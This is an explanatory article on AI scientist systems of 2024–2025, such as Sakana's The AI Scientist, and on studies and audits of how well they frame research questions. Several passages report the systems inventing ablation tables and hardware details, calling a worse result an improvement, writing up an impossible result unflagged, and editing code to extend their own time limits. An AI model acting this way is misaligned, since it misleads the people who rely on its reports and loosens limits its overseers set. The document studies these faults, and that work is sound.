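# AI scientist systems of 2024–2025 and their weakness at framing research questions

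## What an AI scientist system is and what it means to frame a research question

An AI scientist system is a program built on a language model that carries out several or all stages of research, from a first idea to a written paper. Many of these systems do research in machine learning, where experiments can run entirely on a computer. The best-known early example is The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI released in August 2024. At that time, judges tended to find machine-generated ideas novel, but the systems often failed to carry them out. By 2026, the systems could finish the engineering, but experts faulted the systems' choice of questions, reading of the evidence and response to criticism.

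A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict how a text continues. With further training it follows instructions, so it can summarise papers or write computer code, but on its own it only produces text. An agent is a language model connected to a program that runs the commands the model writes and adds the results to the model's input. The scaffold is the fixed code, prompts and tools that turn a model into an agent. If an experiment crashes, the scaffold copies the error message into the model's input and requests a corrected version, up to a number of tries set by a programmer. People usually write the scaffold before the run starts, and a prompt such as "propose an improvement to this program" already determines much about the resulting research.

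In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) uses "AI Scientist" more strictly, only for machines that form hypotheses, test them and revise their beliefs based on the results. King does not think writing a research paper is enough to qualify.

### What happens in a run

A run usually begins when the scaffold gives the model a topic, often with some papers or a working program, and prompts it for research proposals. The model may then score these and discard some. Next, it searches a database of papers and estimates from the results whether someone has already published each remaining proposal. This check is much more thorough in some systems than in others. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 runnable systems, and only nine of them reported any method for checking novelty.

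Then the agent writes the code for an experiment, runs it, fixes it and collects the results. Feedback is most reliable at this stage because much of the work is made up of verifiable tasks, which a program can score, such as lowering a model's error on a fixed test. Next, the model drafts the paper, with figures and citations. Finally, an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares the outputs of people or other models, reads and grades the paper. Sakana AI's version, the Automated Reviewer, scores finished papers as a conference referee would.

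Some systems feed the grades or experimental results into another round. Whether this improves the research depends on self-criticism, a system's ability to find faults in its own work and change course, and on how the system chooses what to try next. Ding and colleagues counted nine systems with such a feedback loop. Only one used an outside measurement to decide what to try next, and it was a materials-science program from 2020, before the present generation of language models. Most of the others used an internal score. So the checks are good in the middle of the process, where code runs or fails, and poor at the start and end, where someone has to judge what is worth studying and whether the result is real.

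### Gap, question, hypothesis, idea

People use "gap", "research question", "idea" and "hypothesis" interchangeably, which causes much of the confusion about what AI scientist systems can do. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) distinguishes the first three. A gap is something missing in the literature, such as an unanswered question, a disagreement or an untested assumption. A research question sets out something to investigate without yet committing anyone to a method or an answer. An idea is a proposed method or approach for answering one or more research questions. A hypothesis, in the ordinary scientific sense, is a proposed answer to a research question, one that evidence could count against.

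Take a small topic in machine learning, wrong labels. An image classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled, and some of the labels are mistakes. Suppose that every published study of the problem had made its wrong labels artificially, by changing some of the correct ones at random. (The example is invented; real studies have gone further.)

- **Gap:** nobody has tested the assumption that human mistakes act like random ones.
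- **Research question:** do the mistakes that people actually make harm a classifier more than the same number of random mistakes?
- **Hypothesis:** they do, because people confuse things that look alike, such as huskies and wolves, and a network can learn a consistent error. If both kinds of mistake cost the same accuracy, that counts against it.
- **Idea:** train the same network twice on the same pictures, once with the annotators' real mistakes and once with an equal number of random ones, and compare the accuracy class by class.

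Sinhahajari and colleagues write the early part of this process as P → G → q, where a set of background papers P leads to the gaps G that they leave, and the gaps lead to a question q. They note that AI scientist systems usually start later, at the idea, and often assume that someone has already supplied the question or topic. An idea can have no research question behind it. For example, a model can propose a training method that gives less weight to doubtful labels, run it, and report that accuracy rose by half a point, but the resulting paper answers no question beyond whether the method helped.

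### What makes a question good

A good research question is open, answerable, specific and consequential. It is open if nobody knows the answer yet and it could come out more than one way. It is answerable if some observation within reach would settle it or at least shift opinion. It is specific if it states what to compare and under what conditions, and consequential if somebody would act differently depending on the answer. The question about human mistakes meets all four criteria. If human mistakes turned out to be worse, researchers would have to repeat their tests with realistic errors, and companies that pay for labels would spend the money differently. "How can we make classifiers more reliable?" is open and consequential, but too vague for a researcher to know what experiment to run.

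A research question can easily be too specific. For example, whether one paper's results would change with 23% wrong labels instead of 20% is a precise question that an afternoon of computing can answer and that probably nobody has asked, but hardly anyone would care about the answer. Sinhahajari and colleagues call a question source-bound when it stays too close to a single background paper, data set, metric or ablation (an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed). In the group's benchmark, RQ-Bench, experts raised this complaint about machine-made questions.

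A research question can rate well on one of novelty, significance and feasibility and poorly on another. Novelty is how far a question, idea or result differs from published work. Significance is how much the answer would matter to other researchers or to practice, and feasibility is whether the available time, money and equipment can produce an answer. An easy way to score high on novelty is to ask something that others passed over because it was dull. The most significant questions tend to be old and famous, so asking them again is not novel, and they are still open because the feasible approaches have failed. A limit of a few hours on one graphics processor strongly favors small variations on something that already works.

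Novelty is also hard to judge because nobody can fully check it when the proposal is made. Ding and colleagues distinguish an idea that a panel rates as new from one that turns out to be new and true after testing. They add that scoring ideas one at a time cannot detect repetition across them. A thousand proposals may each look unlike the published literature and still be variations on a handful of templates.

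Problem choice is deciding which of many possible questions deserves the time and money. Research taste is the judgement used to choose both questions and experiments. King, who is optimistic about automating science, still wrote in August 2026 that people were better at finding questions that are "important rather than merely tractable".

### How much people fix in advance

In *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024), Battleday and Gershman divide research into an "easy problem" and a "hard problem". The easy problem is solving a problem that somebody has already specified, which can still be very difficult. Their example is predicting the shape of a protein. Scientists had settled the input (the amino acid sequence), the output (the three-dimensional structure) and the way to measure error before any learning began. The hard problem is coming up with the problem, which involves deciding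 which phenomena a theory should explain and which constraints it must satisfy.

Battleday and Gershman's best example is the discovery of oxygen. A program called STAHLp started with two statements about what mercury and its calx (mercury oxide) consist of, found that they led to a contradiction, and "discovered" oxygen by resolving it. But in the 1770s, most chemists in continental Europe did not believe that air could combine chemically with other substances. Antoine Lavoisier had to change what counted as chemistry, and then build equipment to measure the air, before anyone could have identified those two statements as the relevant facts. Battleday and Gershman point out that scientists also move back and forth between framing a problem and solving it, and often find halfway through that they are solving the wrong one. They concluded in August 2024 that existing systems could not do this,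 a conclusion that has held up less well than their distinction between the two tasks.

The practical question for an AI scientist system is therefore what a person settled before the run began. That person may have settled any of five things, each of which leaves the system less room than the one above it.

| Fixed by a person | In the wrong-labels example | Left to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Machine learning | The theme, and everything below |
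| Theme | Wrong labels in training data | The gap and the question |
| Question | Do human mistakes do more harm than random ones? | The hypothesis, the idea and the experiment |
| Metric | Accuracy on a fixed set of correctly labelled pictures | Ways to raise the score |
| Starting code | A working training program with its data set | Changes to that program |

The order is only approximate, because a person can hand over starting code without stating any question. The code comes with a data set, a type of model and usually a metric, so a system that is nominally free to ask anything can in practice ask only questions it can test with that code. According to Ding and colleagues, people gave The AI Scientist a topic and a code template, its successor AI Scientist-v2 a reduced template, and Jr. AI Scientist a published paper to improve on.

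Researchers have also proposed numbered levels of autonomy, but these are of limited help. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) puts The AI Scientist at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, because people keep the authority to verify and accept its results. Ding and colleagues put the same system at level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, because its results feed into its next step. A second person coded ten of their systems from the abstracts alone and agreed with the first coder on the level of only half of them. King's scale, also from 0 to 5, addresses framing more directly. At level 3 a system works within a question that people have set, at level 4 it forms subsidiary questions within a broad domain, and at level 5 it identifies important problems for itself.

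An AI system can have a high level of autonomy without choosing its research question. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide for mathematics and machine learning, even at the highest level the human researcher supplies the idea or question and sets the goals, metrics and constraints, after which the agent may work alone for days. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) treats who chooses the question as a matter for policymakers too, and proposes measuring how far AI agents have moved from making operational decisions towards choosing research directions.

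### AM, BACON and Adam

The division of labour is much older than language models. Lenat (1976), in *AM*, a doctoral thesis at Stanford, observed that solving a given problem is usually easier than proposing an interesting and manageable new one. He built the program AM to attempt the harder task. Lenat gave it 115 elementary concepts, mostly from set theory, and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for extending them and estimating which were interesting. AM then repeatedly picked the task with the best supporting reasons from a list. One heuristic directed it to look at the extreme cases of any function; applied to the number of divisors, this picks out the primes. AM went on to conjecture that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, but on its own it found no mathematics that wasn't already known. On the scale above, Lenat had fixed only the field, though he had also supplied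 the criteria for what was interesting. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, later attributed AM's limits to its failure to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up.

BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed from the late 1970s, searched for laws relating variables that a user had named. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, describe how, for a gas, the user named pressure, temperature, quantity and volume, and the program looked for a combination of them that stayed constant. It rediscovered forms of the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law and Snell's law of refraction. For Kepler's third law, the first version used three imaginary planets, at distances D of 1, 4 and 9 with periods P of 1, 8 and 27, so that D³/P² was exactly 1 each time. A later version used figures for the real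 planets. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, objects that for refraction the builders told the program to examine the sines of the angles, which is most of the discovery. When Heeffer fitted a curve to Ptolemy's second-century refraction tables, the result was a quadratic formula instead of the sine law. Langley (2024), in *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery*, still defines the discovery task as one in which the data, the background knowledge and the space of candidate laws are all given.

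The robot scientist Adam, which King and colleagues put into service at the end of 2005, made new discoveries about baker's yeast. It always investigated the same question, which was what gene encodes a given enzyme. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that Adam formed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, tested all of them with its own laboratory robots and confirmed 12. Its builders had supplied a logical model of yeast metabolism and a database of known genes, and every hypothesis linked one gene to one enzyme. They judged one of Adam's conclusions incorrect. The experiments had fitted the prediction that a certain gene encodes glutaminase, but the gene is also involved in regulating metabolism, which could have produced the same growth pattern. Adam's model could not represent that kind of regulation, so the rival explanation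 was not among the hypotheses Adam could test.

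## August 2024: how the first AI Scientist chose its questions

A group at Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, and the universities of Oxford and British Columbia built The AI Scientist. Every run started from a template, a small working program that people had written. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes three templates. Each trained a small version of a well-known model on a standard task and recorded how well it did. It came with a plotting script, an empty conference paper to fill in, and one or two seed ideas, such as changing the learning rate.

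One template trained diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, on four sets of points in a plane, one of which forms a dinosaur. Another trained a small language model to predict the next character of Shakespeare and two other texts. The third was for studying grokking, a poorly understood effect in which a network fits its training examples early but starts to get new examples right only much later, and quite suddenly.

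The template had already fixed the field, the theme, the data, the metric and the result to beat, although Lu and colleagues wrote that from this starting point the system was "free to explore any possible research direction". The diffusion template nearly fixed the question too, because its purpose was to improve the models' performance and it measured how far the generated points were from the real ones. The grokking template left more choice, and Lu and colleagues thought it better suited to open-ended analysis, such as finding out under what conditions grokking happens.

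### The idea archive and the novelty check

The scaffold prompted the language model to act as an ambitious PhD student who wanted to publish a significant paper. The prompt included the template's code and all previous ideas, and the model had to propose a new idea that it could investigate with that code. The idea could not rely on any other data or resources, but it was supposed to matter beyond the particular data set.

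The model first wrote a few lines on the motivation for its idea and how the idea differed from earlier ones. Then it filled in a form with a name, a title, an outline of the experiment, and scores from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. The form had no entry for a research question or a hypothesis. After up to three rounds of revision, the scaffold added the idea to the archive and sent the prompt again with the longer list of ideas.

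Lu and colleagues took this method from evolutionary computation, in which a program makes many variants of its existing solutions and keeps the promising ones. Here the language model made the variants. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a later account by much of the same team, describes the new ideas as "variations or extensions" of those in the archive. The design also allowed the scores of finished papers to go into the archive and influence later ideas. In the runs, however, the team generated all the ideas before any paper had a score, so that it could run many projects at once. This did not lower average paper scores, but it meant that later ideas did not draw on the results of experiments on earlier ones.

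The system searched the literature only after it had generated an idea. The model could search Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, in up to ten rounds, and each search returned the top ten results with their abstracts. If the model found a paper that overlapped significantly with the idea, it marked the idea as not novel. Otherwise the idea passed. The AI Scientist therefore used published papers only to filter ideas it had drawn from a piece of code, whereas the scheme of Sinhahajari and colleagues starts from gaps in the literature.

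Aider, a coding assistant built on a language model, then planned up to five experiments and edited the template to run them, revising the plan after each result. It could try up to four times to fix an experiment that crashed or ran for more than two hours. Aider then wrote the paper section by section from its notes and plots and searched for references in up to twenty further rounds. The Automated Reviewer graded the finished paper.

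### Fifty ideas about grokking

Lu and colleagues published the full list of fifty ideas that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, produced from one seed idea and the grokking template. Many replace one component of the program, such as the optimiser, the starting weights, the activation function or the way the program encodes numbers. Many others keep the training the same but measure how something else changes, such as the network's attention patterns or the complexity of its weights, and plot it next to the accuracy curve.

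The design of the prompt largely explains this. The prompt gave the model the code, and many of the outlines begin with the part of the program to modify. Changing one component was certain to be feasible, and the template supplied a baseline for comparison. A new idea could differ from the earlier ones just by changing another component.

Even so, the list contains repeats. Two ideas have the same name, "mutual_information_grokking". Two propose sudden increases in the learning rate at different points in training, and two more propose showing the network easy examples first. The model produced these repeats even though each prompt contained all the earlier ideas.

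Some of the fifty are reasonable research questions. One is whether a network that has grokked arithmetic on small numbers can handle larger ones. Another compares random with systematic errors in the training labels. But the model's scores gave no reason to prefer these to a comparison of activation functions. The model gave 48 of the 50 ideas a 9 for interestingness, and all but one an 8 or a 9 for novelty. Two of the ideas that scored 9 for novelty then failed the system's own literature check.

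### One idea from template to paper

The paper that Lu and colleagues examined most closely, "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", came from the diffusion template, where a single network takes a noisy point and estimates the noise to remove. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed running two such networks side by side. One would receive the original point and capture the overall shape of the data, and the other would receive an enlarged version and capture local detail. A small extra network would set the weight given to each at each step. Claude scored the idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for both feasibility and novelty, and its search found no close match.

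The experiments ran, and Lu and colleagues were impressed that Aider improved the weighting network after poor early results. They also confirmed that the main numbers in the paper matched the logs. On the dinosaur data set, the KL divergence, which measures how far the generated points are from the true distribution, fell from 0.989 to 0.862, a reduction of 12.8%. On another data set it rose from 0.090 to 0.093, a worse result that the paper presented as a "3.3% improvement". The paper also named the wrong graphics processors, because the model had no information about the hardware and made up an answer.

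The explanation had a more serious fault. The code turned each point's two coordinates into four, as planned, but passed only the first two to the "local" network, which therefore never received the richer input meant to help it with detail. Lu and colleagues suspected that the design, if it worked, did so as a mixture of experts, a common arrangement in which several subnetworks specialise and another network divides the work between them. The two branches also made the network about twice as large, which might account for some of the gain. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the system generally struggled to compare models of different sizes fairly.

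Lu and colleagues thought a human supervisor would probably have advised the system to change the project and study mixtures of experts in diffusion models. That would have meant asking why the change helped, which is a research question. The system had started with a modification and finished with a better score and an explanation its own code did not support. Lu and colleagues compared its work with that of a beginning machine-learning researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not know enough to explain why it worked. The Automated Reviewer recommended rejecting the paper and only partly caught the problem with the enlarged input.

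### What the runs produced

Lu and colleagues ran each template with four language models. The table adds up their counts for the three templates, including the seed ideas that people wrote.

| Model | Ideas | Judged novel | Experiments completed | Papers completed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 154 | 146 | 83 | 83 | $750 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 136 | 69 | 45 | $900 |
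| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 125 | 93 | 90 | $30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 108 | 72 | 72 | $360 |
| Total | 616 | 515 | 317 | 290 | $2,040 |

The models rated 84% of the ideas novel, but only 62% of those got through their experiments, and fewer than half of all the ideas ended in a paper. Each model rated its own ideas, so a high novelty count may just reflect lenient judging. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable of the four, rated 95% of its own ideas novel.

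Lu and colleagues put the cost at less than $15 a paper. Their totals were about $9 a paper with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about $20 with GPT-4o, which often failed to produce a document that would compile. Most of the money went on model fees for coding and writing. The experiments were very small by the field's standards, and the team ran nearly all of them on a single machine with eight processors in about a week.

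Lu and colleagues reported several faults in their system. Different runs, and even different models, often produced very similar ideas, and the researchers suggested giving the system recent papers as a source of new ones. Aider could implement an idea wrongly in ways that were hard to detect. With the language-modelling template, a few ideas lowered the error by leaking the characters the model was supposed to predict. An early version of the writing prompt always required ablations, and when the system had not run any, it sometimes invented the whole table. When experiments hit the time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiment faster.

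"The AI Scientist: Towards Fully Automated Open-Ended Scientific Discovery" advised readers to treat the system's papers as hints to follow up, and not to take their scientific content "at face value". It described the system's ideas as often creative and promising but "too challenging" for the system to implement. In its launch announcement, Sakana AI left open whether such systems could ever propose "genuinely paradigm-shifting ideas".

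### An independent audit

In February 2025, Beel, Kan and Baumgart published *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, which they believed was the first thorough outside test of the system. They chose a subject they knew, the energy use of recommender systems, which are programs that predict what a person will like. They had expected to give the AI Scientist a prompt and let it work, but they first had to write a template, which took about 15 hours.

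Their template trained a simple algorithm to predict film ratings from a standard set of 100,000 ratings. They added two seed ideas, and the system, running on GPT-4o, produced ten more. It judged all twelve novel, but at least two of its ten were already known. One was micro-batching, a well-established technique of processing training examples in small groups. Another was a hybrid form of matrix factorisation, the family of methods that includes the template's own algorithm.

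The two seed ideas were not new either. One of them, e-fold cross-validation, is a way to save energy when estimating a model's accuracy. Researchers had recently proposed it under that name, and their papers were in Semantic Scholar, the database the system searched.

Beel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the ideas may have been new within recommender systems, and in earlier trials they saw the system occasionally reject an idea. GPT-4o also seems to have been especially lenient. In the original runs, it passed all 51 of its grokking ideas, including the seed.

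They also noticed that the scores for interestingness, feasibility and novelty had no apparent effect on what the system did next. Only the yes-or-no novelty label mattered, so the system hardly chose its problems. It could discard an idea because somebody had already published it, but not because the answer would be useless.

In *AI Scientist in Practice*, Papoyan repeated the test on a smaller scale with the same film ratings and language model. The system generated five ideas, all of them already known, and marked four as novel. This supports the audit only modestly, because Papoyan was a student at Siegen, used nearly the same set-up and judged novelty from general knowledge of the field.

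### Why keyword search is a weak test of novelty

The check treated a failed search as proof that an idea was new. The model read at most a hundred abstracts, could stop at any point, and passed the idea if none of them overlapped significantly with it. A careless search was therefore more likely than a careful one to label an idea novel. The check passed e-fold cross-validation as novel, even though a search for the method's name would have found the earlier work.

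Searching for earlier work is harder when the same idea goes by different names. In the grokking list, an idea called "Sparse Subnetworks in Grokking" removes a network's smallest weights and retrains the rest from their original starting values. "Lottery Tickets in Grokking", four places later, does much the same under the procedure's established name. The system passed the first idea but rejected the second. The dual-scale paper probably benefited from the same weakness. If Lu and colleagues were right that it had reinvented a mixture of experts, a search for "dual-scale denoising" was unlikely to reveal that. The paper's related-work section covers multi-scale and adaptive diffusion models but does not mention mixtures of experts.

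The prompt made the problem worse by including the advice that queries work best with a paper's exact title or authors. This helps find papers the model can already name, but the check was meant to find papers it couldn't name.

A narrow idea also passes the filter more easily than a broad one. Micro-batching is an old technique, but perhaps nobody has written about using it to save energy in one kind of recommender algorithm, and each added condition makes an overlapping paper less likely. The filter therefore favoured the small extensions that the template already encouraged.

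A better search engine would solve only part of the problem. Beel's research group, the Intelligent Systems Group (2025), argues that tools that compare texts by meaning are also still far from adequate for detecting overlap between ideas. According to the same post, the team behind The AI Scientist replied that many of the system's missing citations were omissions that human authors also commonly make. This reply is fair when the missing paper is obscure, but less so when the technique is as familiar as micro-batching.

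### Failed experiments and thin papers

In the audit, five of the twelve experiments (42%) failed because of coding errors that Aider could not fix, often after it had tried several faulty versions of the same program. Both seed ideas ran, so the system failed on half of the ten ideas it had proposed itself. The failure rate was similar in the original runs with GPT-4o, where 67 of the 136 ideas that passed the novelty check failed. Three of Papoyan's eight experiments failed.

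Where the code did run, Aider changed little of it. The template was 6,260 characters long, and the first round of edits added 529 characters on average, or about 8%. The later rounds added 118, 83, 66 and 21. Beel and colleagues took this as a sign that the system adapted poorly to its results. The measure is crude, however, because it records the net change in length. Replacing one learning rate with another of the same number of digits counts as no change, and the scaffold's instructions included testing a series of values as an example of a good plan.

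The experiment on e-fold cross-validation is better evidence. The system planned to test the method with the parameter e set to 2, 3, 4 and 5, but the code left it at 2 every time. The system also never re-ran the ordinary method for comparison. In its results, e-fold performed better than the ordinary method, which Beel and colleagues point out is impossible, since e-fold can save energy but cannot outperform the method it replaces. The error was partly due to the scaffold, whose prompt to Aider stated that the baseline results already existed and did not need to be re-run. Still, the system wrote up the impossible result without flagging a problem.

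The seven finished papers had a median of five references each, and only five of their 34 references dated from 2020 or later. Four of the papers contained wrong or invented numbers, and some still had placeholders such as "Conclusions Here". One reported success in saving energy because training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115, without discussing whether a one-second difference was meaningful or why memory use had gone up.

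The audit covered one theme, one data set and one template. It probably did not show the system at its best, because it used GPT-4o and Lu and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the best papers. But some of the faults were common to all the models, and Lu and colleagues had reported many of them themselves.

Beel and colleagues nevertheless called The AI Scientist "a significant leap forward" in automating research. They spent $42 on model fees for the seven papers, which took about 25 hours of human work, mostly by an undergraduate, or roughly three and a half hours a paper. They compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated student rushing to meet a deadline, and estimated that such a student would need 20 to 40 hours to write one. They regarded the poor methods, failed experiments and weak literature search as technical hurdles that later systems would probably overcome.

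## September 2024 to June 2025: people test machine-made research ideas

In the runs of The AI Scientist, the language models judged the novelty of their own ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had people judge instead. The three Stanford researchers recruited 104 specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. Of these, 49 wrote one research idea each, and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a program had written them. (Some people did both, but nobody reviewed their own idea.)

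Every idea had to be about prompting, which means getting better answers from a language model by changing the text it receives, usually without retraining it. Si and colleagues chose prompting because such projects are cheap and they wanted ideas that other people could later carry out. They also set seven topics: bias, coding, safety, multilinguality, factuality, mathematics and uncertainty. Each writer picked one, and the team's agent produced an idea on the same topic, so that reviewers would not favour one side just because its topics were more exciting. The writers had ten days and spent five and a half hours on average. They received $300 each, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best ideas.

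The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic it retrieved up to 120 papers, generated 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. Because the ranking was imperfect, Si also picked 49 of the agent's ideas by hand, and 17 of these were among the agent's top 49. All human and machine proposals followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in a uniform style. In a small trial, experts trying to tell the two kinds apart were right only half the time.

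The reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10. The table gives the averages over all reviews.

| | Human ideas | Agent's top picks | Agent's ideas, picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Si and colleagues tested the novelty gap in three ways, because reviews of the same idea are not independent and some reviewers are more generous than others. When they counted every review separately, the gap was significant at p < 0.01, meaning a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time if the two kinds of idea were equally novel. When they first averaged the reviews of each idea, p was 0.03 for the agent's top picks. When they compared each reviewer's scores for the two kinds of idea, the machine ideas scored 0.94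 points higher, also with p < 0.01. Feasibility and expected effectiveness did not differ significantly in any test. The agent's top picks had no significant advantage in overall score either, though the hand-picked ideas did in two of the three tests.

Reviewers found the machine ideas more novel, but they were not comparing them with the researchers' best work. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas, which is about the median. The reviewers also agreed poorly. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two halves and checked whether both halves sorted the same ideas into the best and worst quarters. The halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 72% for submissions on language models to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

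According to the reviewers' comments, human ideas tended to address common problems with known techniques, and some reviewers thought them likely to work but not groundbreaking. Machine ideas were often vague about implementation, used data sets that did not fit the problem, or assumed that a model could reliably detect its own false statements. One proposal called for further training of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. These faults did little to lower a proposal's overall score, which correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but barely with feasibility (0.10).

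### Four thousand ideas, two hundred of them distinct

The prompt for each new idea included the titles of all the earlier ones and an instruction not to repeat them. Even so, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct. Si and colleagues measured similarity with a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. The share of new ideas fell with each batch until the total levelled off, so another 4,000 attempts would have added very little. The AI Scientist had shown the same tendency in a list of only fifty ideas about grokking.

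The exact number depends on the threshold, which the team chose after looking at sample pairs. The topics were also narrow, and there is no human figure for comparison because nobody asked a person for 4,000 ideas on one topic. Still, each reviewer saw at most seven ideas and so could not notice the repetition. Si and colleagues worried that wide use of such tools would make research more uniform.

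We can learn little from the novelty scores about how well the agent frames research questions, because Si and colleagues had fixed much of the question in advance. One of the topics they gave the agent was "novel prompting methods that can improve factuality and reduce hallucination of large language models". This specifies the goal and the type of solution, leaving the agent to choose a narrower problem and a method. The team also excluded analysis papers, surveys and position papers from the agent's reading because it considered them too subjective to evaluate. A researcher who wanted to ask why models make false statements, rather than propose another way to reduce them, would usually write an analysis paper. The human writers worked under the same restrictions, so the study fairly compared the methods that people and the agent proposed.

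### Looking for the source

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 machine-written research documents, including proposals from the agent that Si and colleagues had built and papers by The AI Scientist. The experts looked for existing work that each document resembled and scored how closely the methods matched, rather than rating how new the document seemed. When an expert reported a close match, Gupta and Pruthi asked the researchers who wrote the earlier paper to check it.

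Gupta and Pruthi counted 12 of the 50 documents (24%) as confirmed cases of either paraphrasing existing work, with methods that matched step by step, or borrowing heavily from it. The figure rises to 36% with the matches that experts reported but nobody confirmed. They also report that a further 32% of the ideas overlapped partly with earlier work. The documents did not acknowledge the sources.

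An expert who rates a proposal's novelty on first reading is largely reporting whether it reminds them of anything. Suppose a model proposes "trust-guided learning", which gives less weight to training examples with doubtful labels. A reviewer who does not know the name or recall the older methods that do the same thing will probably find it new. An expert whose job is to find the source will ignore the name, write down what the method does at each step, and search for papers that do those things. The search gives the expert a specific paper that other people can read and compare with the proposal.

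The reviewers in the Stanford study spent about half an hour on each review, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to earlier papers to show that a method was not new. But nobody had told the reviewers to assume that a source existed for the ideas they were judging.

Gupta and Pruthi's instructions carry the opposite risk, because people who expect plagiarism tend to find it, and almost any method resembles an earlier one when described generally enough. Asking the original authors is a useful check, but they may be biased towards seeing their own work in other people's. Byeongjun Park, however, saw close similarities between a machine-written manuscript and his own methods but did not think the two were close enough to count as plagiarism.

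The 24% figure is also hard to judge without a comparable figure for people's work. After a reviewer of the paper objected to the lack of a control group, Pruthi and Gupta (2025) told the conference's chairs that they had added an analysis of human-written papers from PeerRead, a public data set. This helps, but finished papers are not a close match for proposals. A fair comparison would have experts search for the sources of the 49 human ideas in the Stanford study.

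The two findings are compatible, since machine ideas can look newer than human ones even if a quarter of them are borrowed. This may be partly because their borrowing is harder to spot. Reviewers could often see what a human idea built on. One remarked that an idea differed from an existing technique called program-of-thought by only one extra step. A machine proposal that borrows just as much, but under a new name and without a citation, will seem more original.

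The systems' built-in novelty checks had missed the borrowed documents. In a separate controlled test, Gupta and Pruthi deliberately had a language model plagiarise known papers, and the automated detectors they tried were inadequate at catching the copies. Software that compares wording is of little use because a language model can describe the same method in entirely different words. Tools that search for related papers can miss the right one, as Beel and colleagues found when they audited The AI Scientist.

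The team behind The AI Scientist replied that human authors leave out citations too. This is a reasonable defence when the overlap is partial, but a weak one when every step of a method corresponds to a step in one earlier paper. Si and colleagues did not cite the plagiarism study in their next paper on the subject, in June 2025.

Gupta and Pruthi's scale applies to methods, so it doesn't measure whether the questions were borrowed too. In the opening wrong-labels example, the proposed experiment trains an ordinary network twice in the usual way. An expert could find the source of every step in minutes, but the question about human mistakes would still be worth asking. People also invent elaborate new methods for problems that nobody needs to solve.

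### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Si and colleagues had planned from the start to test the ideas in practice. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one idea from the first study; 24 worked on a machine idea and 19 on a human one. They chose their preferred topics but were randomly assigned an idea, and they did not know where it came from. They had three months and worked for 103 hours on average, at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and each submitted code and a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know the ideas' origin, wrote 181 reviews.

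The participants could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Si and colleagues checked every change, and they stopped one project because the idea was so vague that the participant had to invent the method. Reviewers gave the two groups nearly identical scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, so poorer execution in one group is unlikely to explain the results.

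| | Human ideas: before → after | Machine ideas: before → after | p-value for the difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 0.004 |

The human ideas' scores changed little, except for a moderate fall in the overall rating. The machine ideas lost between one and two points on all four measures and finished below the human ideas on each. Their larger fall is statistically significant for every measure, which is good evidence that they lost their advantage.

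The evidence that the order reversed is much weaker. When every review is counted separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall score, though not on novelty. But the four or five reviews of each project cover the same experiments, so they are not independent. When Si and colleagues averaged each project's reviews and compared the 43 projects, none of the differences in final scores was significant. They had preregistered the hypothesis that the final scores would differ, and concluded that they had too little data to confirm it.

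The fall may also look somewhat larger than it was. The 24 machine ideas that people carried out had an average excitement score of 5.65 beforehand, compared with 5.18 for the full set of the agent's top picks in the first study and 5.45 for the hand-picked set. By chance, the ideas carried out seem to have been ones that the first reviewers liked more than usual. Measured from 5.18, excitement would have dropped by about 1.3 points instead of 1.8, which is still large.

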